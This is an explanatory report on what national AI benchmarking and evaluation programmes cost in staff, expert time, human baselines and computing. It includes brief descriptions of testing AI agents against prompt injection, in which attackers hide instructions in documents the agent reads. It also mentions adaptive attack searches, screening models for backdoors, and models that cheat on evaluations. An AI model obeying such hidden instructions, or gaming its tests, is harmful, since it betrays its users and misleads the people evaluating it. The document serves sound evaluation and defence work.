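# What national AI benchmarking and evaluation programmes cost in money and staff

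## What does a national AI evaluation programme do, and what does its budget have to cover?

A national AI evaluation programme is the standing staff, tests, computing and procedures that a public body uses to examine AI systems. The oldest programmes are decades old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory, began testing automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, and according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* it has since run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of systems. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since 2026.) Most other programmes began in 2023 or later, as governments set up institutes to test general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Nine countries and the EU now cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation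 and Science, which published joint advice for evaluators, *Best Practice*, in July 2026.

The budget of a national AI evaluation programme has to cover running tests, as well as the staff who write them, check that they measure what they should, replace them when they stop working, and turn the experience into methods that other people can use.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system, such as running a benchmark, having experts try to elicit harmful behaviour, or running a trial with human participants. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) likewise uses evaluation as the broader term, with testing as one strict, repeatable method under it.

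Usage varies, however. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", and acknowledges that others call the single set a "benchmark". This difference affects unit cost estimates. In May 2026 NIST announced, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that its AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. One such exercise can include many benchmarks, so dividing a budget by 40 would at best give the cost per exercise, not per benchmark.

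A standard is a document from a recognised organisation that sets out an agreed measurement method or requirement. NIST publishes standards in the United States, and the main international publishers for AI are ISO and IEC, which work through joint committees. Most standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a large buyer requires them.

### How a test becomes a standard

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, illustrates the early steps. Scale AI, which produces training and test data, developed it with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure may yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale then tested roughly 30 leading models. By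 the company's own figures, models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use.

Other evaluators then need to be able to repeat the result, but keeping the test secret makes this hard for outsiders. Scale keeps the DualChem data out of circulation so that no model can have seen the questions in training. The International Network recommends the same precaution, but it also advises evaluators to check whether others have reported results on the same benchmark. One way around the problem is NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST scores them on hidden data in a closed environment. This protects the questions, but NIST has to build and run the environment.

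The next step is written guidance. In January 2026 the US centre released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes its content partly to the centre's experience of testing models with leading US developers. Six months later the International Network built its own advice on that draft. The Network recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts: a handful of questions for exploration, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. A 600-question benchmark would then have 120 to 180 questions for the reported score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and very large benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning, but someone still has to pay for the questions that don't count towards that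 score.

NIST has continued to publish drafts of this kind. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, covers measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

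Guidance becomes a standard only when a committee adopts it. Since March 2025 NIST has been trying to shorten this stage with "zero drafts", near-complete texts that it prepares before the formal process begins. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects public comments, writes and revises a draft, and submits it to a standards organisation. It plans to submit the draft on AI testing first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led US committee for AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft as a new project, SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, decides whether to take it up. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation.

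At the end of July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, the testing draft was still an outline. It was deliberately general because NIST judged that methods were changing too fast for a standard to prescribe them. Laboratories therefore mostly contribute vocabulary and procedure to the standards committee, and usually not the test questions, many of which will be obsolete before the standard appears.

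A regulator can also write evaluation requirements directly into its own rules. For example, developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Public purchasing can have a similar effect. The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

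### Who does the work

NIST is a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes its standards work as carrying out research before standardisation, lending experts to committees and helping organisations apply the results. NIST can recommend a method but cannot require AI developers to use it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research. It does not license models or issue fines, and it says its access to unreleased models comes from close collaboration with companies.

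The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them. A regulator may have to defend its findings against a legal challenge, so it probably needs more documentation and more lawyers per test than a research institute.

The US centre fits more than one of these categories because it is an institute inside a standards body, NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that CAISI tracked frontier models, security and competition with China, while the Information Technology Laboratory worked on measuring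 trustworthiness, generative AI evaluations and technical standards. CAISI's budget is therefore only part of what NIST, and the US government as a whole, spends on AI evaluation.

### The work of one programme

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI six tasks:

- develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- reach voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
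- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad, both against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome and in international standards.

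The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". Half of these tasks are largely negotiating, drafting and attending meetings, which a budget for test runs alone would not fund.

For the testing itself, NIST listed four types in March 2026, and they make very different demands.

CAISI tests general capability with automated evaluations in software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. Once the evaluation software works, most of the money goes to computing and to the engineers who check the output.

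**National security.** CAISI assesses whether models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It chairs TRAINS, a taskforce to which other agencies contribute specialists. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements NIST announced that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments. This work needs secure rooms and staff with security clearances. Other agencies pay some of the specialists, so CAISI's accounts don't include that cost.

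NIST calls its evaluations of Chinese models "rapid-fire" evaluations. Their timing depends on when the developer releases the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI had to fit its assessment around that date. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Evaluators don't need an access agreement for such a model, but they need the hardware if they host it themselves, and the International Network warns that a badly configured copy can perform worse than the original.

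Building an environment to test the security of AI agents can be a software project in its own right. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser, and an attacker may hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. To test for this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that searches for new attacks by repeatedly varying the most successful ones, because NIST found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

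### Where the money goes

Seven categories cover these activities.

| Category | What it includes | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers, scientists, subject experts, and people for contracts, security and policy | Every year |
| Test development | Question writing, expert review, simulated environments, scoring rules | With each new test |
| Computing and model access | Queries to developers' models, hardware for open-weight models, access agreements | With each model and each repetition |
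| Human participants | Volunteers in trials, human baselines, people who check automated scoring | With each study |
| Secure facilities | Classified rooms and networks, closed test servers | Mostly at the start, then running costs |
| Upkeep | Repairs, fresh questions, checks for leaks | Every year, and more when models improve quickly |
| Standards work | Drafting, answering comments, committee meetings, travel | Over several years for each standard |

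A human baseline measures how well, or how fast, people do the same tasks. Without one, a score of 10 per cent on a hard benchmark is difficult to interpret. Standards work takes up skilled people's time, though it seems cheap next to computing. For example, someone has to read the 400 or so submissions NIST received when it asked for views on the security of AI agents.

A simple equation shows how the categories combine over a year:

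annual cost = F + (M × v) + (K × b ÷ L)

F is a programme's fixed costs: core staff, secure facilities, standards work and routine upkeep. M is the number of models it tests, and v is the extra cost of testing each one. K is the number of benchmarks it keeps in service, b is the cost of building one, and L is the number of years a benchmark stays useful.

The work of testing grows faster than the number of models suggests. Running 30 models once through 600 questions produces 18,000 answers. The International Network recommends several attempts per question, because a model's answers vary between attempts, and five attempts would bring the total to 90,000. Evaluators also have to do elicitation, which means searching for the prompts and supporting software that bring out a model's full ability. They have to repeat much of this for each model, and they have to read transcripts to catch cheating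 or misunderstood instructions. There is no agreed minimum cost for a valid evaluation, because the Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first and whether versions of a test that use less computing are good practice.

The last term exists because benchmarks lose their value through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data and inflate the model's score. A programme that keeps twelve benchmarks in service must build four replacements a year if each lasts three years, but twelve a year if each lasts only one, even if it tests the same number of models. Faster progress in AI therefore raises the cost of keeping the same number of useful benchmarks in service.

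The terms are not fully separate. The same engineer may build a benchmark and later test a new model, and a programme that tests many more models will eventually need more core staff.

### Reading the budget figures

US budget documents contain three kinds of figure that are easy to confuse. A budget request is the amount the President asks Congress to provide, an authorisation is the amount a law permits the government to spend on a purpose, and an appropriation is the amount Congress provides. Authorisations and appropriations are both laws, so "enacted" can describe either, but an authorisation provides no money unless Congress also appropriates it. Congress may also appropriate one sum for a broad area of an agency's work and leave the agency to divide it. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISSI "is allocated" $10 million per year, which could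 mean either that Congress reserved that sum for the centre or that NIST assigned it from a larger appropriation.

UK and US budget figures for the same financial year overlap by only six months, because the UK year runs from April to March and the US year from October to September. The UK's AI Security Institute also lists its priority access to national computing facilities separately from its annual funding, so a comparison of cash budgets can miss this access.

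The unit for staffing is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working year, so two chemists working half time make one FTE. A headcount counts each person once, whatever their hours. The AI Security Institute reports a headcount of "100+ technical staff", which excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams and does not show how many people work part time.

The all-in cost per FTE is salary plus benefits, facilities, equipment and administration for one working year. With a hypothetical salary of $150,000 and another $100,000 for everything else, a $5 million budget pays for 20 people, rather than the 33 it would cover on salary alone, and leaves nothing for test computing, outside question writers or trial volunteers. Adding those items to the budget risks double counting, especially of secure facilities, which some estimates include in the all-in cost and others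 list separately.

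## What does it cost to build a benchmark or a safety evaluation?

The main cost of building a benchmark is subject experts' time. Public figures for well-known benchmarks range from tens of thousands of dollars to perhaps $2 million, but none covers the full cost. One developer announced the size of a prize fund, and a researcher at another recalled roughly what one stage had cost. A fuller estimate has to start from hours and wages.

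Building a benchmark or safety evaluation takes seven steps: defining what the test measures, writing the tasks, having experts review them, measuring how people perform on them, building the scoring software, piloting the test, and documenting the result. Several of the best-documented cases date from before 2025. They are good evidence of how the work is done, but their costs reflect prices at the time.

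### Defining what the test measures

This step costs little because a small team with a few advisers can do most of it, but it determines what the later steps cost.

The developers of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, wanted questions that clever outsiders could not answer by searching the web, and they could only show this by having outsiders try. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as a test set, skilled non-experts with full web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34 per cent right. People who held or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field got 65 per cent. Having one non-expert attempt each question therefore takes more than 224 hours of skilled work, which a benchmark that claimed only to be difficult would not need.

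METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, faced a similar choice when deciding whom to time on its tasks. It wanted to express a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein explained that timing random people off the street would produce useless numbers, because they would never do this work. METR therefore looked for people with reasonable expertise in each area and had to pay them accordingly.

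### Writing the tasks

The cost of a question depends on how scarce suitable writers are, how long the question takes to write, and how many drafts fail. Writers of reading-comprehension questions are easy to find. *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of questions about long texts, hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and paid them an average of $21.05 an hour, including bonuses. A related experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), paid almost exactly the same. It also had the cost of selecting its writers, which involved sifting 112 applications and running a qualification round to find 14 people.

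The people who can write research-level questions have better-paid work to do. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI attracted nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries by offering a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The pool works out at $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set.

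The average is misleading, because the organisers paid for at most 550 questions. Everyone else with an accepted question got co-authorship of the paper instead. Paying $500 for every question in the final set would have cost $1.25 million. Contributors also went unpaid for unsuccessful attempts. They made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the leading models failed to answer and that went on to human review. Fewer than a fifth of those ended up in the public benchmark. An agency that commissions questions under contract would normally have to pay for at least some of the rejected work. It would also have less public credit to offer if it wanted to keep the questions and their authors confidential.

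FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 70 mathematicians wrote the problems under strict data protection, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Public evidence on the price is weak. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, posting as flying buttress, put the total at $400,000 to $2 million, citing job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and a project lead's salary of $200,000 a year for seven months.

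That estimate assumed about 1,000 problems. For 300 problems, the same fees come to $90,000 to $300,000, and the project lead adds about $117,000. The total is roughly $210,000 to $420,000, or $700 to $1,400 per problem, excluding the monthly retainers that were also advertised. This is only a plausible order of magnitude, because advertised fees may differ from actual payments.

Tasks for AI agents take more work to build than questions do. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the full version of METR's HCAST suite contains 189 tasks in 78 families, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task needs instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the outcome. Rein told AXRP that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work. Adapting work that people have already done saves developers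 some effort and makes a task more realistic, but they still have to convert it to run inside the test software.

### Having experts review them

Reviewers have to be able to solve a hard question to check it properly, so they are about as scarce as the people who write them. Developers also have to write extra questions because some fail review. GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset of GPQA, includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Of GPQA's 448 questions, 198 qualified, so the subset required more than two finished questions for each one it includes.

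Each of the 13,000 or so surviving questions in Humanity's Last Exam received between one and three first-round reviews from people with graduate degrees. If each review took five minutes, the round required between 1,100 and 3,250 hours of work. Organisers and trained reviewers then approved the final set in a second round. The $500,000 in prize money went to question writers, so the reviewers' labour is an additional cost. Five minutes is also very little time to rework a graduate-level answer, and any errors that reviewers miss add to maintenance costs later.

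### Measuring how people perform

Collecting human baselines often takes more paid hours than any other step. The best public record comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which combined 97 HCAST tasks with two other METR suites. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours, and the other suite has 66 tasks that each take seconds.

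METR used more than 800 human baseline attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Participants in the longer tasks were professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nearly all the hours went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which took about four and a half hours each. Of those attempts, 286 succeeded, so METR needed almost nine hours of paid work for each successful baseline.

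Kwa and colleagues mention bonuses for success and speed but don't give the hourly rate. Rein, speaking from memory, told AXRP that the HCAST baselines cost "at least tens of thousands, possibly low hundreds of thousands of dollars". At an assumed $50 to $100 an hour, 2,529 hours would cost $126,000 to $253,000, so the upper part of his range looks more likely. Neither figure includes the cost of METR's own staff, who recorded participants' screens and audio and reviewed the recordings to prevent cheating.

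The payment scheme caused some of the failures. Because bonuses depended on success, a contractor who was stuck could earn more by giving up early and moving on to another task. Paying a flat rate would remove that incentive but would also reward slow work.

The choice of participants affects a human baseline's result as well as its cost. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a few real problems from METR's own code. Contractors are easier to hire than people who already know the code, but the resulting baseline measures how newcomers perform.

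Longer tasks cost more because they take more hours, they need more specialised people, and more attempts fail. If a task takes 40 hours, half of all attempts fail after the full time, and participants earn $100 an hour, three successful baselines would cost $24,000. As models become able to do longer work, benchmarks that still challenge them become more expensive to calibrate. METR already relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of its HCAST tasks, which are much cheaper but less certain.

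### Building the scoring software

Developers of question sets can keep grading cheap by restricting the form of the answer. About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice and the rest have short, exact answers, so a language model can check whether a response matches the correct answer. This restriction excludes open-ended problems from the benchmark.

For each agent task or family of tasks, somebody has to write and test a program that inspects what the agent has done. In mathematics, the effort needed to build checkers can vary widely between benchmarks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one benchmark of open problems in which each problem has its own verification program. *FrontierMath Erdős* itself, a set of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, instead requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Its developers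 need a precise Lean statement of each conjecture, but not a separate checker.

Some developers have people do the scoring. In another benchmark described in the same paper, 30 expert referees assessed 39 written proofs, with two or three referees on each, or between 78 and 117 expert reports in total. Human scoring saves money on software at the start, but the organisers need new reports whenever they test another model.

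A test of an agent may also need a simulated workplace, such as the replica of Google's office software that CAISI built for its agent security tests. Cybersecurity evaluations often use a network range, a group of computers set up to resemble an organisation's network, which the agent tries to break into. Building one is similar to building a small corporate network, except that nothing must be able to escape from it. Engineers have to install realistic software, plant weaknesses that are neither obvious nor impossible to find, record the agent's actions and restore the network after each attempt. Published prices for these ranges are hard to find.

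### Piloting, documentation and the steps that developers skip

A pilot run finds tasks that are broken or ambiguous before anyone relies on the scores. METR began with 71 short tasks and dropped five because more than one participant had failed them. Each short task took less than a minute, so piloting them was quick. Piloting an eight-hour task takes at least a day of a specialist's time, and repairing it may mean redoing the baselines.

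*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on which steps developers leave out. The team interviewed policymakers, model developers and other users, drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark, and scored 24 existing benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. Two reviewers assessed each benchmark. Average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but 6.2 for implementation, which covers the code and infrastructure that let other people run the test.

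Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had one for only some results. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any report of statistical uncertainty. Without that information, a user cannot tell whether a two-point gap between models is real or due to chance.

The *BetterBench* scores do not include each benchmark's cost, so they cannot show that cheap benchmarks are worse. Many of the missing items would cost little. A contact address, comments in the code and a working script take days of staff time, compared with the thousands of hours that go into tasks and baselines. Repeated runs add computing costs but need no new tasks. A small budget is therefore only part of the reason these items are missing. Developers probably also stop once they have results to publish, because adding the missing items mainly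 benefits other people.

A government that reuses an existing benchmark avoids the cost of writing it but may have to pay for any checks its developers left out. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score of the 24 benchmarks assessed, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. *BetterBench* found both in Inspect, the evaluation software of what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The *BetterBench* criteria set only a minimum standard, and deciding whether a test measures, say, the ability to help with a chemical attack still requires specialists in that field.

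### Why safety tests cost more

An evaluation team cannot use an open competition to collect questions on the most sensitive subjects. Humanity's Last Exam banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, a sensible rule for a project that invited submissions from all over the world and published the results. A team that wants such questions has to find authors among a small number of trusted specialists, store the material securely and limit who can see the answers. If the work is classified, authors, reviewers and engineers all need clearance, though some of them may be on another agency's payroll, as in CAISI's TRAINS taskforce.

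Some safety questions also require evidence about people. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference well within the range of chance.

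The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. Together they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, nine times the total for METR's baselines. Hong and colleagues say that participants were paid by the hour with a completion bonus, but don't give the rate. At an assumed $20 an hour, wages alone would have been about $450,000.

The team also needed a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which is equipped for work with agents of moderate risk, and separate rooms for the two groups. It supplied laptops, phones, cells, reagents and genetic sequencing. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and did no assessment themselves, so that the researchers would not know who had used a language model. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee oversaw the work. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and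 two philanthropic organisations funded the trial. Several companies also helped with recruitment, space and equipment, so a grant total would understate the resources the trial used.

To meet safety rules, the participants made a harmless virus, and the team kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. Safe substitutes avoid the expense of high-containment laboratories, but leave some doubt about how far the results apply to the real hazard.

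The trial also shows that an inaccurate pilot can leave a study too small. The researchers had used pilot simulations to predict success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would have needed about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part, to reach the planned 90 per cent chance. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials in future, both of which would cost more.

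For a government, a laboratory trial of this kind is most worth the money as an occasional check on whether cheaper tests predict results in the physical world. A trial takes months and covers only the models available at the time, whereas a question set can screen every new model.

### A worked example

This example uses a suite of 200 expert-written agent tasks, each with two reviewers and three human baselines. The figures are assumptions chosen to show how the costs combine. Outside experts earn $100 an hour. Staff cost $125 an hour, based on an all-in annual cost of $250,000 per FTE and 2,000 hours of work. The developers commission 250 drafts to keep 200. An average task takes a person four hours, a little less than METR's average attempt.

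| Step | Assumed work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Define the measure | Staff time | 400 | $50,000 |
| Write tasks | 250 drafts, 10 hours each | 2,500 | $250,000 |
| Expert review | 250 drafts, 2 reviewers, 2 hours each | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Human baselines | 200 tasks, 3 attempts, 4 hours each | 2,400 | $240,000 |
| Scoring software | 200 tasks, 6 staff hours each | 1,200 | $150,000 |
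| Pilot and repairs | Staff time | 400 | $50,000 |
| Documentation | Staff time | 200 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **8,100** | **$865,000** |

This comes to about $4,300 per task. The estimate excludes computing, recruitment, secure facilities and the checking of recordings, so a real project would probably cost more than $1 million. Outside experts supply 5,900 of the 8,100 hours, and the staff hours are little more than one FTE. A programme could therefore have enough employees to manage such a project but not enough contract budget to carry it out.

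The total depends most on the baselines and the experts' pay. If the developers need three successful baselines per task and half of all attempts fail, as happened at METR, the cost rises by $240,000 to about $1.1 million. If the average task takes 16 hours instead of four, three attempts per task cost $960,000 and the suite costs nearly $1.6 million, even if every attempt succeeds. Doubling the experts' rate to $200 an hour, which is conceivable for people with rare skills and a security clearance, raises the original total to almost $1.5 million.

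A set of 200 short-answer questions would cost $150,000, about a sixth of the price of the agent suite. This assumes that each of the 250 drafts takes three hours to write, that two reviewers spend half an hour each on it, that there are no human baselines, and that everything else takes only 400 staff hours. The question set is the better purchase for a subject where short answers are good evidence of what a model can do, but it would not show whether an agent can complete a day's work unaided.

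## What does it cost to run evaluations on each new model?

Published costs for running a benchmark on one model range from less than a dollar to more than $20,000, and an evaluator pays again for each new model. Staff time can easily cost more than computing on question sets and short agent tasks, though computing can cost more on tasks that take an agent hours or days.

### The running-cost formula

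The cost of testing a batch of models is roughly:

running cost = (models × tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token) + staff time for elicitation and for reading transcripts

The cost of running evaluations on a single model is the term v in the equation for a programme's annual cost. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. They charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes, so evaluators have to price the two separately.

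Running one of Epoch AI's tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could cost up to $10,000 for output alone. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs at each of a set of unsolved mathematics problems, and can write up to one million tokens per run. *FrontierMath Erdős* puts the number of problems at 50, which allows 200 million output tokens per model. GPT-6 Astra's price is $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models.

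Reasoning models, agents and long tasks raise nearly every term in the formula. The number of models becomes the number of configurations, because developers sell the same model at several levels of reasoning effort and evaluators can run it with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents that work through a computer's command line. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark's leaderboard contained 101 agents with 23 kinds of scaffolding when the data were collected. Each agent attempted 89 tasks five times, so the leaderboard required about 45,000 attempts.

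A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the customer pays for that text too. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $0.82 per task at its lowest effort setting and $3.26 at its highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's best score but cost $7.63 per task. It wrote 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000.

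Agents use more tokens because they work in a loop. The model takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, usually reprocessing much of the earlier history at each step. UK AISI compared token use with the time a human expert needs, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. Token use therefore grows much faster than task length, with 60 times as much human time corresponding to roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. OpenAI's cheapest rate for GPT-6 Astra is $1 per million tokens, for input the model has recently processed. Even at that rate for every token, one attempt at a week-long task would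 cost at least $1,000.

### What published evaluations have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs. The team tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The team ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time needed from weeks to hours.

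Costs varied widely between benchmarks. A full evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, which would have raised the cost of the whole project by half.

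The cost of running a benchmark also depends on the scaffold. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it shows that the cost of running a single benchmark can vary ninefold.

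*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* later put the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight of the nine benchmarks at roughly $800, excluding staff time.

Some benchmarks require agents to train their own models, so the evaluator pays for processors as well as tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one run of MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500 and takes 1,800 processor hours. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the results. A more expensive grading model would have cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. These estimates use OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a better guide to how the costs break down than to current prices.

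*FrontierMath Erdős* limits each attempt to $300 and 72 hours. Each model gets one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, so a standard run should cost at most $20,400. Epoch AI tested five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any conjectures, with two. The other four ran out of budget on every attempt, which is why models that score zero are the most expensive to test on this kind of benchmark.

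Astra's run probably cost more than the $300 limit per attempt implies. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software counted spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that hit the limit had actually used $545 to $572. That implies a total of $36,000 to $38,000 at list prices. *FrontierMath Erdős* corrects the score by leaving out a solution that cost $405, but a paying customer would still have owed the money spent above the limit.

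Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolding. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The standard run cost $18,000 to $19,000 for each of the two solutions that counted, and would have cost about $10,000 each if the $300 limit had held. The extra attempts were useful mathematically, but they did not follow a fixed protocol, so their results cannot be used to compare models' scores.

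| Evaluation of one model | Published cost | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Eight agent benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| MLE-Bench, one run | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, one run | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős, standard run | Up to $20,400 | *FrontierMath Erdős* |

### How much should an evaluator let a model spend?

A low token cap saves money but can make a capable model look weak. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that leading models have, since November 2025, been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical cyber evaluations allow. With more tokens, the models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. If an evaluation costs $2,000 at the usual limit, running it with 10 to 50 times as many tokens would cost $20,000 to $100,000.

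*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found similar gains in mathematics, academic questions and command-line tasks. Newer models gained more at large budgets, so a token limit that suited last year's models may understate what this year's can do. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code.

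For current agents on long tasks, UK AISI's result is a better guide than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which seems to contradict it. Kapoor and colleagues found in the latter that higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but they changed an effort setting, not the total budget for a task. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, while an agent may need millions for an hour-long task. The models they tested also predated the change that UK AISI observed.

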